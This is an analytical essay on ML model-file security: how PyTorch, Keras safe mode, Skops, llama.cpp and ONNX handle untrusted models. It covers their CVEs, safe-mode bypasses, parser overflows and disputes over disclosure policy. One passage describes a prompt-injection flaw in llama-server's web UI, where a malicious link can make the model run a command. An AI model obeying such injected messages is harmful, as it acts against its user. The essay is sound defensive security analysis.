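Debian still lists CVE-2026-4538 as unfixed in its newest PyTorch package, along with eight later entries about other loaders. Two of those are about reading .pt2 files, and two are about `AOTIModelPackageLoader`, which opens compiled models. Another is about `load_state_dict_from_url`, which downloads and loads weights, and which users might well expect to have the same protection as `torch.load`. Most of the older entries on Debian's list are about crashes in individual functions, which are a separate dispute.

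Under the version 2.6 policy, the maintainers could reject reports about these loaders without contradicting themselves. They had called only safetensors and the restricted `torch.load` safe, so a .pt2 file from a stranger fell under the general rule that a model is a program. However, the function names give users little indication of which loaders are meant to be safe.

### Weights from a stranger and code from someone else

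A state dict doesn't contain the model's structure, so the user still needs a Python class that defines the model. In the policy, the maintainers recommend distributing weights and code separately, and that users check who wrote the code. They also write "do not run any pip installed package". Taken literally, this would rule out PyTorch itself, which many people install with pip, Python's standard installer.

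How much the restricted mode helps depends on where the model's code comes from. Suppose a stranger retrains a well-known image model to recognise birds and shares the new weights. The user builds the model from a library already on the computer and loads the weights with `weights_only=True`, so the restricted reader checks everything the stranger supplied. If the stranger has instead invented a new design and supplies a script along with the weights, the danger is in the script, as Digregorio and colleagues pointed out, and the setting for the weights makes no difference.

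For the first user, a narrow promise of safety is better than none. It gave Zhou a reason to look for vulnerabilities and the maintainers a reason to publish them, and users learned which version to install. The default also protects people who have never read a security policy.

The argument against promising that `weights_only=True` is safe is that the promise can make people careless. Someone who would otherwise have used a sandbox may have relied on the setting in version 2.5.1, when it was not safe. This harm is real but probably small, since HiddenLayer observed that people often don't use sandboxes anyway.

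Other tools also present `weights_only=True` as safe without stating its limits. Bandit is a program that searches Python code for security mistakes, and its rule B614 lists `weights_only=True` and safetensors as the "two safe alternatives" to an ordinary `torch.load`. The restricted mode accepts text, dictionaries and any class the user has added, as well as tensors, but Bandit's documentation says it ensures that only tensors are loaded. A programmer who follows Bandit's advice may also never see the warning about memory corruption.

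Developers who build libraries on PyTorch may be held responsible for behaviour that PyTorch's maintainers regard as documented. In February 2026 Michael DePlante reported that a checkpoint could run code through PyTorch Image Models, a Hugging Face library. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) treats this as a vulnerability in the library. The advisory came out in July, and the library's developers fixed the problem in version 1.0.26. People who use such a library may never call `torch.load` themselves, so its developers choose the loading mode for them.

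## Keras: is safe mode a security boundary?

Keras's safe mode is harder to make secure than PyTorch's restricted mode because a .keras file holds the model's structure as well as its weights. The loader has to build the whole model from an untrusted file without running untrusted code. Keras is affiliated with Google, but Google's security team and the Keras team disagree about whether safe mode is a security boundary.

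Digregorio and colleagues compared how five widely used toolkits save models. They found only two methods that restore a complete model and are openly advertised as secure: Keras's safe mode and Skops. Skops is a format for models made with scikit-learn, a toolkit for older statistical methods. The researchers read the source code of both methods and found three flaws in each, all of which allowed arbitrary code execution.

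### What safe mode promises

The JSON file inside a .keras archive, config.json, describes the model's layers. A simplified description of one layer looks like this:

`{"module": "keras.layers", "class_name": "Dense", "config": {"units": 10}}`

Dense is Keras's standard layer, which multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, and this one has ten outputs. The loader treats the JSON text as a list of things to build, though it looks like a description. It finds the class `Dense` in the module `keras.layers` and builds an object from it with `units` set to 10, much as a pickle reader would.

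The obvious danger is the Python code that Lambda layers can store. Since version 2.13, Keras's `load_model` function has had a `safe_mode` setting, on by default, that raises an error when a .keras file contains such code. With the setting off, loading "has the potential to trigger arbitrary code execution", according to the Keras documentation page *Whole model saving & loading*.

Read strictly, the developers' promise is only to block Lambda code. But someone who learns that code may run with the setting off will naturally conclude that it can't run with it on, and the name "safe mode" encourages this. In the CVE Program's terms, the ban on Lambda code is an explicit security policy and the wider conclusion is an implicit one.

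The CERT Coordination Center added to this impression in April 2024 by issuing CVE-2024-3660 for the Lambda problem in older versions of Keras and advising users to leave safe mode on. Google regarded the problem as documented behaviour, but CERT issued the CVE to give users a reason to upgrade to version 2.13.

Until 2025, safe mode itself had no CVEs, but this was weak evidence that it worked. Digregorio and colleagues found that the Keras developers had fixed at least one security hole without announcing it. In January 2025, the developers stopped the loader from accepting pickle data in a rarely used type of weights file. Someone had reported this problem to huntr in February 2024, but huntr appears to have rejected the report.

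### Each fix and the way around it

CVE-2025-1550, the first safe mode flaw to get a CVE, could be exploited without stored Lambda code. The loader imported whatever module config.json named and accepted almost any function from it as a layer. Python's standard modules include functions that start other programs, so a crafted model could use one as a layer and supply its arguments through config.json, which describes each layer's inputs. Safe mode checked only for Lambda code, so it raised no error.

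*Inside CVE-2025-1550* describes how Akçam independently found the same vulnerability. The Keras developers fixed it by allowing imports only from Keras and a few related packages. Digregorio and colleagues say this fix came in version 3.9, but MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-1550* (2025), lists only versions before 3.8.0 as affected. A user with version 3.8.0 who checks the record may wrongly conclude they have the fix.

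About a week after version 3.9 came out, *Is TensorFlow Keras “Safe Mode” Actually Safe?* (2025), an article by the software security company JFrog, described a way around the fix. Instead of containing code, a Lambda layer can name an existing function and list the arguments to call it with, and safe mode did not block this. The fix required the function to come from Keras, but Keras has a function that downloads a file from a web address into a chosen folder, which programmers use to fetch training data. An attacker could craft a model that uses this function to place a file anywhere the user is allowed to write, which is often enough to take over the machine. The vulnerability was assigned the identifier CVE-2025-8747.

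Digregorio and colleagues reported the same weakness at around the same time and found a more direct way to exploit it. Keras has an internal function that turns safe mode off. A crafted model could call this function during loading, and Keras would then run any Lambda code it found, even if the user had set `safe_mode=True`. This method has its own identifier, CVE-2025-9906.

The fix in version 3.9 checked where a function came from, but the danger depended on what the function did. In version 3.11.0, the developers therefore added a check that anything the loader takes from an imported module is something Keras is designed to save, such as a layer. They also blocked several internal functions by name.

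That still left layers that were dangerous in themselves. HiddenLayer's *Unsafe deserialization function leads to code execution when loading a Keras model* (2025) describes one, TorchModuleWrapper, which lets a Keras model include part of a PyTorch model. It is a genuine Keras layer, so it passed the new check. But config.json held the PyTorch part as pickle data written as text, and Keras loaded it with `weights_only=False`, the setting that PyTorch's maintainers forbid for untrusted files. The flaw affected versions 3.11.0 to 3.11.2, all of which already had the new check. HiddenLayer scored it 9.8 and reported it on 30 July 2025. The developers published a fix two weeks later and agreed to a CVE on 25 August.

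The last flaw that Digregorio and colleagues found in Keras, CVE-2025-9905, was simple. Keras still opens models in its older format, HDF5 (.h5 files), but it did not pass `safe_mode=True` to the code that reads them. Any Lambda code in the file therefore ran without a warning or an error. The earlier fixes did not prevent this because they applied only to the newer format.

The documentation did say that safe mode worked only with the newer format, and CERT had pointed out the same gap in April 2024. The original report, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025), acknowledges that the behaviour was in some sense intentional but calls it misleading. The reporter asked several colleagues, all security researchers, what they would expect when loading an .h5 file with `safe_mode=True`, and none expected Keras to ignore the setting, even after reading the documentation. This was a small,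 informal test, but if specialists misread the documentation, ordinary users probably do too.

### Google and the Keras team disagree

The researchers first sent the HDF5 report to Google's Open Source Security Team, which handles such reports for projects affiliated with Google. Their two earlier reports to this team had led to CVEs, but the team marked this one "Won't Fix (Infeasible)".

In the discussion that followed, quoted by Digregorio and colleagues, Google's security team wrote that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary" because it did not consider the mode reliable enough. The panel that judges reports had changed its mind about this while dealing with the previous flaw. The team advised people not to rely on safe mode "for that level of protection" and admitted that "safe mode" was "maybe a poor name". In another exchange about the Keras flaws, the team wrote that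 a true safe mode "in Python for this isn't really possible" and that "models are code". TensorFlow's maintainers also treat models as code in their policy.

But Google's security team added that it did not speak for the Keras team, which might see the matter differently, and suggested raising it on GitHub. The researchers had already written to the address in Keras's SECURITY.md and got no answer. They then sent a private report through GitHub, which the Keras team accepted, fixing the flaw in version 3.11.3. The researchers had proposed only an error message when someone used safe mode with an .h5 file, but the Keras team made safe mode work for .h5 files, with the same limits on Lambda layers as in the newer format.

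Google, the CNA for Keras, issued CVE-2025-9905 for a report that its own security team had declined. The two decisions may be consistent, because Google can use a CVE to notify users that a new version fixes a problem without promising that the repaired feature will withstand future attacks.

Google's security team had good reasons to doubt safe mode. Researchers had found several ways to bypass it within a few months, and some of them worked because the previous fix was too narrow. Calling safe mode a security boundary would have meant promising that it would withstand attacks, and the team had no grounds for that promise.

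However, "infeasible" was wrong about this flaw, which the Keras team could fix mainly by passing a setting from one function to another. A safe mode that no file can ever defeat may well be impossible, but that is a poor reason to leave a known hole open when it is easy to fix. Many people also rely on safe mode, whatever Google calls it. In a survey by Digregorio and colleagues, most respondents who had worried about code execution stopped worrying once safe mode was on.

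The main argument against continuing to repair safe mode is that each repair makes it look more trustworthy than it is. A clearer name would reduce this problem without leaving users exposed to unrepaired flaws.

Fixes also help only the people who install them. Digregorio and colleagues counted downloads in the three weeks after version 3.9.0 came out. That version was downloaded most, but the next two, 2.15.0 (1.1 million downloads) and 2.13.1 (900,000), both dated from 2023.

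### Safe mode in 2026

The Keras team has kept defending safe mode. The release notes for version 3.13.2 (January 2026), reproduced in NewReleases' *pypi Keras 3.13.2*, list a change to TFSMLayer, a layer that runs a TensorFlow SavedModel inside a Keras model. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026), a .keras file could make version 3.13.0 load an attacker's SavedModel even with safe mode on, and the attacker's graph ran when someone used the model. TensorFlow's maintainers consider a SavedModel a program, so Keras could not make it safe and could only refuse to load it, which it now does in safe mode.

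Two flaws published in July 2026 arose because safe mode can be on, off or unset. The `load_model` function turns it on by default. But a program can also copy a model, or build a single layer from its description, without choosing a value. According to Corgea, which sells tools for finding security flaws in code, versions 3.14.0 and 3.14.1 treated "unset" as "off" for Lambda layers, so stored code could run. Since version 3.15.0, only an explicit "off" disables the protection for these layers. OSV's *CVE-2026-12481* (2026) gives the Lambda flaw a score of 8.8.

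TorchModuleWrapper had the same weakness, and public records conflict on whether version 3.15.0 fixed it. The description in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12484* (2026) lists that version as vulnerable, while the version list in OSV's *GHSA-v2w2-w228-c444* (2026) lists it as repaired. Neither flaw affects someone who only calls `load_model` with its default settings. They matter more to companies whose software converts or inspects models that customers upload.

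Safe mode also doesn't restrict how Keras reads weights. HDF5, which the newer format still uses for weights, lets one file refer to data stored in another. A crafted weights file could refer to a private file on the user's disk, and Keras would load that file's contents as weights. Anyone who later received the saved model, or could study its outputs, might recover the private file's contents.

The developers blocked these references in version 3.13.2, but GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Keras package* lists two later problems of the same kind. Version 3.13.2 still allowed virtual datasets, another HDF5 feature with much the same effect, and two functions in version 3.14.0 skipped the new checks. NewReleases' *github keras-team/keras v3.12.2* describes an update to an older series of Keras that blocks both the references and virtual datasets, and also applies the checks to old .h5 models.

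These fixes suggest that the Keras team treats a safe mode bypass as a flaw in Keras, whatever Google's security team calls the mode. But people keep finding new bypasses, and a user who opens a stranger's model is at risk if someone has found one that Keras hasn't fixed.

### Skops: asking the user to approve

Hugging Face introduced Skops in 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle for scikit-learn models. A .skops file, like a .keras file, is a ZIP archive with a JSON description of the objects to build. Skops trusts some types (classes and functions) by default but, unlike Keras, lets the user decide whether to allow the rest. It lists the other types it finds in the file, and loading fails unless the user approves them.

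This works only if the list matches what the loader will do, and in CVE-2025-54412 it didn't. Python's `operator` module offers basic operations, such as addition, as functions, and a .skops file could specify one by module and name. A user who approved `sklearn.SomeModel.add` would actually run `operator.add`, because the loader ignored everything before the last part of the name. Addition is harmless, but the same module has a function that can call any other function, and an attacker could hide it behind a name that looked like an ordinary part of scikit-learn.

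CVE-2025-54413 also made the list misleading. A .skops file could make Skops fetch a part of an object it had already built, then a part of that part, and so on. In Python, such a chain can lead from a harmless model object to the built-in functions that run code. The user saw only a type name for the object, which the file's author could choose freely, and was not shown the parts.

CVE-2025-54886, a flaw in Skops, resembles the HDF5 flaw in Keras. Skops may open a model file when it produces a model card, a page that describes the model. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-54886* (2025), if the file was not a ZIP archive, Skops switched without warning to joblib, a loader that allows unrestricted code execution. This happened whatever the file was called, so even a pickle file with a name ending in .skops would be loaded with joblib.

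The maintainers of Skops fixed all three flaws together with the researchers, and there was no dispute about whether they counted:

| CVE | Score | Fixed in | What the fix does |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-54412 | 8.7 | 0.12.0 | Requires the stated module to be `operator` |
| CVE-2025-54413 | 8.7 | 0.12.0 | Checks the stated type against the real object and lists every part the file asks for |
| CVE-2025-54886 | 8.4 | 0.13.0 | Uses joblib only if the user explicitly allows it |

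The Skops maintainers had promised security more clearly than the Keras team. They described Skops as "secure persistence", though they warned that it was still in development and might have unresolved security problems. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Skops package* lists no new flaws in the first half of 2026. That is encouraging, but far fewer people may be looking for flaws in Skops than in Keras. Hugging Face's scanners did not support the format and labelled two of the researchers' malicious Skops files "Safe".

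Even an accurate list helps only if someone reads and understands it. In 2024 HiddenLayer pointed out that both examples in scikit-learn's tutorial would have let malicious code run, because they approved everything in the file. Parts of Skops did the same internally, including a tool for updating old files. A user who downloaded a model to predict house prices is unlikely to know whether an unfamiliar function from a statistics library is safe to approve.

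### Whether JSON offers any protection

Digregorio and colleagues conclude from these flaws that a file format cannot guarantee safety. Keras and Skops use JSON, which many people consider safer than pickle, to describe objects that the loader then builds from program code, so safety depends on the loader's checks. The researchers argue that a more expressive format gives an attacker more to work with, whatever notation the file uses.

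Other loaders support this argument. XGBoost, which makes predictions by combining many decision trees, also saves models as JSON. Its models all have the same basic structure, so the file supplies only the details and the library supplies all the code.

| Loader | Notation | What the file can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| safetensors | JSON header and raw numbers | Tables of weights |
| XGBoost | JSON | Decision trees of a fixed kind |
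| PyTorch, restricted mode | Pickle | Tables of weights and a short list of other types |
| Keras, safe mode | JSON | Almost any layer in Keras, with its settings |
| Skops | JSON | Trusted types and whatever the user approves |

By this measure, a pickle file loaded in PyTorch's restricted mode is closer to safetensors than a .keras file is, although pickle has the worse reputation.

The researchers go further and recommend treating every shared model as code. That is sensible advice for Keras and Skops, but too broad for the formats in the first two rows of the table. The researchers found no flaw in XGBoost's JSON files, which they describe as containing no executable code, and they left safetensors for future research. A file in either format can do harm only through a bug in the program that reads it.

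The argument also doesn't show that JSON is as dangerous as unrestricted pickle in Keras itself. A pickle reader that refused to call named functions could no longer open many ordinary pickle files. But the Keras developers can restrict what each name in config.json may refer to, and they have done so several times without giving up the format.

Keras's developers could restrict loading much further, as ONNX does, with a loader that accepts only a fixed set of mathematical layers and never imports anything a file names. It would reject Lambda layers, TorchModuleWrapper and TFSMLayer without having to check whether their contents are safe. Google's security team is probably right that Python can't safely load every model that Keras users want to share, and this loader would avoid that problem by rejecting many of those models, including harmless ones. Users of the harmless models would then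 be tempted to turn the protection off, as PyTorch's users are.

Such a loader would also have to check the layers' settings. Keras's StringLookup layer turns words into numbers using a vocabulary, which can be set to a list of words or the location of a file that contains them. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1487* (2026) describes a flaw, first published in 2025, that let a crafted model use this setting to make Keras open a private file or contact another computer, even with safe mode on. The model file needed only a piece of text in the vocabulary setting, not Lambda code or an unusual function. A strict loader could still allow this layer if it accepted only a list of words as the vocabulary.

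## llama.cpp: a data format with a warning to sandbox untrusted models

A GGUF file cannot name a Python function, a Keras layer or a TensorFlow operation for the loader to fetch. Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025), a blog post by two members of its open-source security team, recommends GGUF for sharing weights and settings without executable code. The post contrasts GGUF with pickle and SavedModel, which "are designed to include arbitrary code".

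Yet llama.cpp's maintainers tell users to always run untrusted models in a sandbox, much as PyTorch's maintainers do for models that are programs. They also say they don't consider the topics this advice covers to be vulnerabilities. But they have repeatedly fixed bugs that only a malicious GGUF file would trigger, and published them as vulnerabilities.

### How llama.cpp reads a GGUF file

llama.cpp reads the header, settings and table descriptions before it loads any weights, and at every step it acts on numbers that the file's author chose, including the length of each piece of text. Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, a study by the security company Cyera, explain that the code uses the counts, types and dimensions to decide how much memory to reserve and how far to read. The developers wrote llama.cpp in C and C++, where programmers manage memory by hand and a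 program can write past the end of a buffer without any error message. A missed check can therefore become memory corruption, the main way for a GGUF file to run an attacker's code.

CVE-2025-49847 shows how easily it happens, even to a programmer who has thought of the danger. A language model's vocabulary is a list of pieces of text, called tokens, which a GGUF file stores among its settings. Before llama.cpp copied a token into a buffer, it checked that the token would fit. For the check, though, it converted the token's length to a 32-bit number that can be positive or negative. The highest such number is 2,147,483,647, and somewhat larger values come out negative. Take a buffer of 8 bytes and a token of 3,000,000,000 bytes:

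- length in the check: 3,000,000,000 − 4,294,967,296 = −1,294,967,296
- length in the copying: 3,000,000,000

llama.cpp refused a token only if the buffer was smaller than the token's length. It read the length of a three-billion-byte token as a negative number, so an eight-byte buffer passed the check and llama.cpp would copy all three billion bytes into it. Debian's bug report *llama.cpp* describes the possible result as memory corruption and potential code execution. A file containing such a token would be large, but people who download language models are used to files of many gigabytes.

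llama.cpp has to interpret the chat template, which can contain conditions and loops, for example to go through a conversation's messages and mark who wrote each one. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18581* (2026) covers a flaw in llama.cpp's template parser, in which a malformed expression makes an internal check fail. Its severity score in the entry is only 1.9.

Templates have posed a more serious risk in llama-cpp-python, a separate package that lets Python programs use llama.cpp. Ecosyste.ms' *python314Packages.llama-cpp-python* lists a critical advisory in which a template in the model's settings could run code. The attacker didn't need memory corruption, because a template interpreted in Python can reach Python's own functions unless the programmer prevents it. llama.cpp's interpreter is written in C++ and doesn't use Python, so an attacker would again need a bug.

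### What changed in January 2026

On 11 January 2026 the maintainers merged two changes to their security policy. The first, by the developer ngxson, has the title *security: narrow down the scope of what we consider a vulnerability* (2026). The table compares the policy before that date with a version from a few weeks later:

| | Before 11 January 2026 | A few weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted models | Always use a sandbox | Same |
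| Topics under "Using llama.cpp securely" | Not vulnerabilities | Same |
| Parts of the project covered | No list | `src`, `ggml`, `gguf-py` and some of the server |
| Evidence | No stated requirement | A working demonstration |
| Use of AI in reports | Allowed, if the reporter discloses it and checks the report by hand | Only to assist; no reports written entirely by AI |
| How to report | Privately, with at least 90 days for a fix | Same |

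The covered folders contain both of the project's GGUF readers, one in C++ (`ggml`) and one in Python (`gguf-py`), and the vocabulary code behind CVE-2025-49847 (`src`). The template is the only part of a GGUF file that llama.cpp interprets, but its parser is in `common`, which is not covered. Bugs in the parser are therefore outside the policy, and the maintainers ask people to report them as ordinary public issues. According to INCIBE, someone reported CVE-2026-18581 to the project through an issue and got no response before the CVE entry was published.

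The maintainers explained some of their reasons in the discussion of the second change, *security: make it clear about subtopics in server* (2026). llama.cpp comes with a server that answers requests over a network, and ngxson was planning to add support for MCP, a protocol that lets language models use outside tools. This feature is meant for people running the server on their own computer, and ngxson wanted to prevent anyone from reporting a problem with it as a vulnerability. The new policy also excludes bugs that only let an attacker make the server unavailable, except those in the GGUF readers. Another developer, who had merged the first change quickly, called it "urgent".

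Nobody in that discussion mentions model files. The maintainers seem to have listed `ggml` and `gguf-py` while trying to cut down on reports, mostly about the server, and may not have considered what the list implied for crafted models.

### Whether a parser bug counts as a vulnerability

Suppose a crafted GGUF file overflows a buffer, and no honest developer's file would ever do so. The policy supports two opposite answers.

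A maintainer who wanted to reject the report could point to the section "Using llama.cpp securely". Its first topic is untrusted models, and the maintainers write that none of its topics are vulnerabilities. The list of covered folders doesn't contradict this, because it limits where a vulnerability can be without making every bug in those folders a vulnerability. On this reading, llama.cpp's position is close to TensorFlow's, and the user's mistake was opening the file outside a sandbox.

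The reporter could reply that `gguf-py` exists to read and write GGUF files. If malicious files never counted, there would be little reason to list it, since people rarely need protection from a file whose author they trust. The inclusion of `ggml` is weaker evidence, because that folder also holds the code that runs the model's calculations, and ordinary users' prompts can reach that code.

The maintainers' treatment of the server gives the reporter a better argument. Under the same heading, they also advise people not to use the server at all on untrusted networks. Read literally, the exclusion would therefore cover every attack on the server over the internet. But ngxson wrote that the security programme for the server should "only target use case of public network deployment", which is the use the maintainers advise against. ngxson cited an advisory about the flaw in Debian's *llama.cpp*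 (2026), CVE-2026-21869, as an example of what was still covered. A client could send the server a negative number where only a positive one made sense, and the server would then write outside its memory.

So for the server, at least, the maintainers still fix flaws that harm people who ignored their advice. It would be consistent to do the same for people who ignore the advice to sandbox untrusted models.

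The literal reading, under which bugs that need an untrusted model don't count, would also exclude almost every bug in the GGUF readers. The maintainers define untrusted models as those "created by unknown developers or utilizing data obtained from unknown sources". Companies that publish language models seldom disclose all of their training data, so nearly every popular model fits the second half of the definition. The maintainers soften this by adding that trust in a model "is not binary", which is sensible advice for users but doesn't help sort bug reports.

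### What the maintainers did with such bugs

In January 2024 Neil Archibald of the software company Databricks found that the GGML library did not check GGUF files carefully enough, which led to several memory corruption bugs. He told the developers on 23 January, and they had patches ready on the 29th, according to Willison's *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities*. Debian's list of llama.cpp flaws includes five CVEs from 2024 for buffer overflows in the GGUF library.

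The maintainers treated the two main GGUF bugs of 2025 as vulnerabilities. They fixed CVE-2025-49847 in build b5662 and published an advisory, and the description in Debian's report includes the phrase "a malicious model". The other bug, CVE-2025-53630, was in the function that first reads a GGUF file, where a calculation could produce a number too large for the program to store. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) scores it 8.9. The project's page also has an advisory for this bug, and GitHub, which hosts the project, assigned the CVE number, so no outsider imposed it against the maintainers' wishes.

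Debian's developers gave both bugs the severity "grave", their second-highest level. They rated the server's negative-number bug only "important", although an attacker could send the number over a network without persuading anyone to open a file.

The fix for CVE-2025-53630 was incomplete. A later advisory on the project's page describes a way around it, apparently CVE-2026-27940, the buffer overflow from March 2026. The developers fixed that too. By then the policy had excluded untrusted models for at least two months, so the maintainers did not treat the exclusion as a reason to reject a bug in the parser.

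This record mostly supports the reporter's reading. But Tokarev and Itach write that the maintainers closed several of their advisories on llama.cpp without fixing anything, although most of those flaws were not in the GGUF readers.

A fix in llama.cpp also takes time to reach everyone who needs it. The GGML library exists both on its own and as a copy inside llama.cpp, and the developers first repaired CVE-2025-53630 only in the copy. In a reply to the bug report on this flaw, Debian's *llama.cpp* (2025), a Debian maintainer explained that the newest llama.cpp no longer worked with the older separate library, so Debian could not update just one of them. The maintainer planned to ask for the two to be synchronized automatically whenever a CVE came up. The delay was short in this case. Debian's *CVE-2025-53630* lists a repaired library with a snapshot date of 11 July, one day after the CVE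 was published.

Many people run llama.cpp inside another program without installing it themselves. Ollama, LM Studio, Jan and GPT4All use it, according to Tokarev and Itach. Users of these programs depend on the programs' developers to add each fix, and may not know that a bug in llama.cpp affects them.

### The end of private reporting

The early 2026 policy still asked people to report vulnerabilities through a private GitHub advisory. The maintainers wanted time to release a fix before attackers learned of the bug.

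The project later stopped accepting private reports. *Unrecoverable Process Abort via Oversized Tensor Allocation*, an undated bug report on Hugging Face, describes the private programme as disabled. It quotes the project as saying "Emails will be ignored" and notes a request to submit patches publicly. The reporter turned to huntr, which offered $1,500 for flaws in GGML. These instructions contradict the early 2026 policy, so they must be newer. Tokarev and Itach were still able to file a private advisory in about April 2026, which suggests the change came after that.

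A public post from 18 July seems to confirm it, though the post is weaker evidence than the report on Hugging Face. Corona (2026), in *User prompt injection (CSRF) of the llama-server's Web UI (llama.cpp)*, describes a flaw in the server's web page that could let a malicious link send the model a message in the user's name. If the user had let the model run commands, the message could make it run one. Corona had reported this as a public issue, "as requested in the project's security instructions". But the January policy had already excluded the web page and directed such problems to the public tracker, so Corona might have reported the flaw publicly even while private reporting was still open. The report on Hugging Face concerns a bug in `ggml`, which the January policy covered.

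The maintainers were probably overwhelmed. They describe themselves as volunteers working "on a reasonable-effort basis", and even before January they were asking other contributors to help review private reports. Other projects had the same trouble. Stanley (2026), who coordinates security reports for several large projects, wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that their processes were "bursting at the seams under the current flood of reports", and listed the effort of handling them all in private as one of the difficulties.

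The stricter rules on AI fit this explanation. Before January, the maintainers expressly allowed people to use AI to find vulnerabilities and write reports. The newer policy limits AI to "an assistive capacity" and refers to llama.cpp's *AGENTS.md* for the details, but that file is mostly about code. It lets contributors use AI to learn how the project works or to review code that a person wrote, as long as a person writes most of any new code.

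This leaves unclear the common case where a researcher uses AI to find a bug, then confirms it by hand and writes the report without help. A person wrote the report, and searching for bugs resembles the code review that *AGENTS.md* permits, but AI did the hardest part. The rules may also have become harder to follow since the maintainers began asking for public patches. If *AGENTS.md* still applies, a researcher can't simply attach an AI-written fix, even a correct one.

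Public reporting lets anyone help fix a bug and users avoid strangers' files until it is fixed. If AI tools make parser bugs easy to find, attackers may find the same ones anyway, so 90 days of secrecy protects users less than it used to. Public reporting is riskiest for bugs in file formats, because a demonstration may include the crafted file itself, which an attacker can adapt and upload while programs such as Ollama still contain the old parser. A May 2026 advisory on both GGUF readers also appeared on a public mailing list.

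### Whether the warning fits a data-only format

The wording of llama.cpp's policy closely resembles PyTorch's and TensorFlow's. PyTorch's maintainers exclude the topics under an almost identical heading. The llama.cpp maintainers write that there are "no reliable methods" to detect malicious models, and TensorFlow's maintainers write much the same. Somebody probably adapted one policy from another, though llama.cpp's lists no author.

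Some of the borrowed text doesn't suit GGUF. In the section on servers that run several customers' models, the maintainers warn about users "sending graphs to execute under another tenant's identity" and about "running code provided by others". A GGUF file contains neither graphs nor code. In the main warning, they also describe a sandbox as protection from "potentially malicious code". The danger is in the parser, but a careful user who learns that GGUF files contain no code could reasonably conclude that the warning doesn't apply.

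Sandboxing untrusted models is still good advice because it limits the damage from undiscovered bugs. Debian lists 38 CVEs for llama.cpp, 25 of them with 2026 numbers. Several affect the server or an Android example rather than file loading, but the code that reads GGUF files has had serious flaws in each of the past three years.

The exclusion is harder to justify than the advice. llama.cpp's maintainers can't argue, as TensorFlow's can, that a memory bug gives an attacker nothing new. A GGUF file has no operation for writing a file or opening a network connection, so a bug in the parser may be the attacker's only way to run code. Someone who chose GGUF over pickle for safety loses that protection if the parser has such a bug.

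The maintainers of quant.cpp, a much smaller program that also reads GGUF files, assume the opposite. They write in their security policy that the program "processes untrusted model files" and list the GGUF parser and the vocabulary code among the places where an attack could come in. They promise to answer reports within 48 hours. However, they had published no security advisories, so this promise has had little public testing, and it is easier to make for a project that few researchers examine. Still, their policy shows that the GGUF format doesn't force maintainers to exclude crafted files.

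llama.cpp's maintainers could state that memory corruption from a GGUF file is a vulnerability and still recommend a sandbox. PyTorch's maintainers do much the same with their restricted loading mode, which they repair but advise people not to rely on. For llama.cpp this would mostly put into writing what the maintainers did in 2025 and early 2026. It might also bring in more reports, which the volunteers are already struggling to handle. They may have changed the wording since, as the project has released many versions: Debian packaged version 1.1.0 in November 2026.

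## ONNX and ONNX Runtime: models treated as untrusted input

ONNX's maintainers say in writing that if a crafted model corrupts memory while their software reads it, the fault lies in the software. llama.cpp's maintainers have followed the same rule, mostly without writing it down. ONNX's maintainers treat a computation graph as possibly hostile data, whereas TensorFlow's maintainers treat one as a program. But ONNX's promise covers only reading and checking a model, and most people also want to run it, usually with other software.

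### One format, two projects

ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is both a file format and a Python library for working with it. The library opens and saves models, checks them against the format's rules and converts them between versions. It can also work out the dimensions of every tensor in a model's graph, which is called shape inference. ONNX Runtime, a separate project run by Microsoft, computes the model's outputs.

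Even vulnerability records can confuse ONNX with ONNX Runtime. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-14647* (2026) reproduces VulDB's entry for a July 2026 bug in shape inference. The entry lists ONNX Runtime as the faulty component, but the source file it cites belongs to ONNX. The mistake is easy to make because ONNX Runtime reuses some of ONNX's code.

ONNX describes its format as an "extensible computation graph model" with built-in operators, its term for operations. None of the standard operators is equivalent to TensorFlow's ReadFile or WriteFile.

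ONNX files use Protocol Buffers, Google's compact format for structured data, which limits each file to 2 gigabytes. A language model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each needs 14 gigabytes, so developers can store large tables of weights in separate files. The model file then lists each table's file location, starting position and length. An ordinary ONNX model can therefore make the software open another file, which has caused several of ONNX's security problems.

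### What ONNX's maintainers promise

The *ONNX Security Assurance Case* is a document in which the maintainers list possible attacks and explain how the software withstands them. The first draft, which ONNX (2026) dated February, includes a diagram that puts "User-provided ONNX models" in an "Untrusted Zone". Three of the draft's six threats involve a crafted model attacking the software that reads it:

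| Threat | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes the software run code | Critical | Medium |
| The model corrupts memory during deserialization | High | Medium |
| The model uses up memory or other resources during parsing | Medium | High |

The diagram shows two boundaries. The first is between the untrusted model and the ONNX library, where the maintainers listed validation, schema checks and size limits. The second is between the library and the computer's memory and files, where they listed bounds checking and a C++ technique that releases memory automatically.

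The draft overstated the first set of checks, saying that the software validated every model by default and rejected unknown fields. Version 1.2 of ONNX (2026), dated August, reversed both claims. Loading a model does not run the checker, so a program must call `onnx.checker.check_model` itself to get the full check. Even a model that passes may break some of the format's rules. The software keeps unknown fields so that it can open files from newer versions. The draft was probably mistaken on this point, since software for Protocol Buffers normally keeps unknown fields.

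When it loads a model, the library still rejects malformed Protocol Buffers data and checks the locations of external files. The maintainers' main promise is now memory safety. They say the package "aims to provide memory-safe parsing of untrusted protobuf bytes", and the same aim covers the checker, shape inference and version conversion.

| What someone does with a stranger's model | Memory corruption | Using up memory or time |
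|---|---|---|
| Loads, checks or converts it with the ONNX library | In scope | Out of scope |
| Runs it in ONNX's reference implementation | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Runs it in ONNX Runtime | Not covered | Not covered |

The reference implementation computes a model's outputs in Python so developers of other runtimes can compare results. The maintainers write that it is "not yet considered safe for production use on untrusted inputs". The February draft excluded ONNX Runtime by name as a separate project, and the August version covers only the ONNX library.

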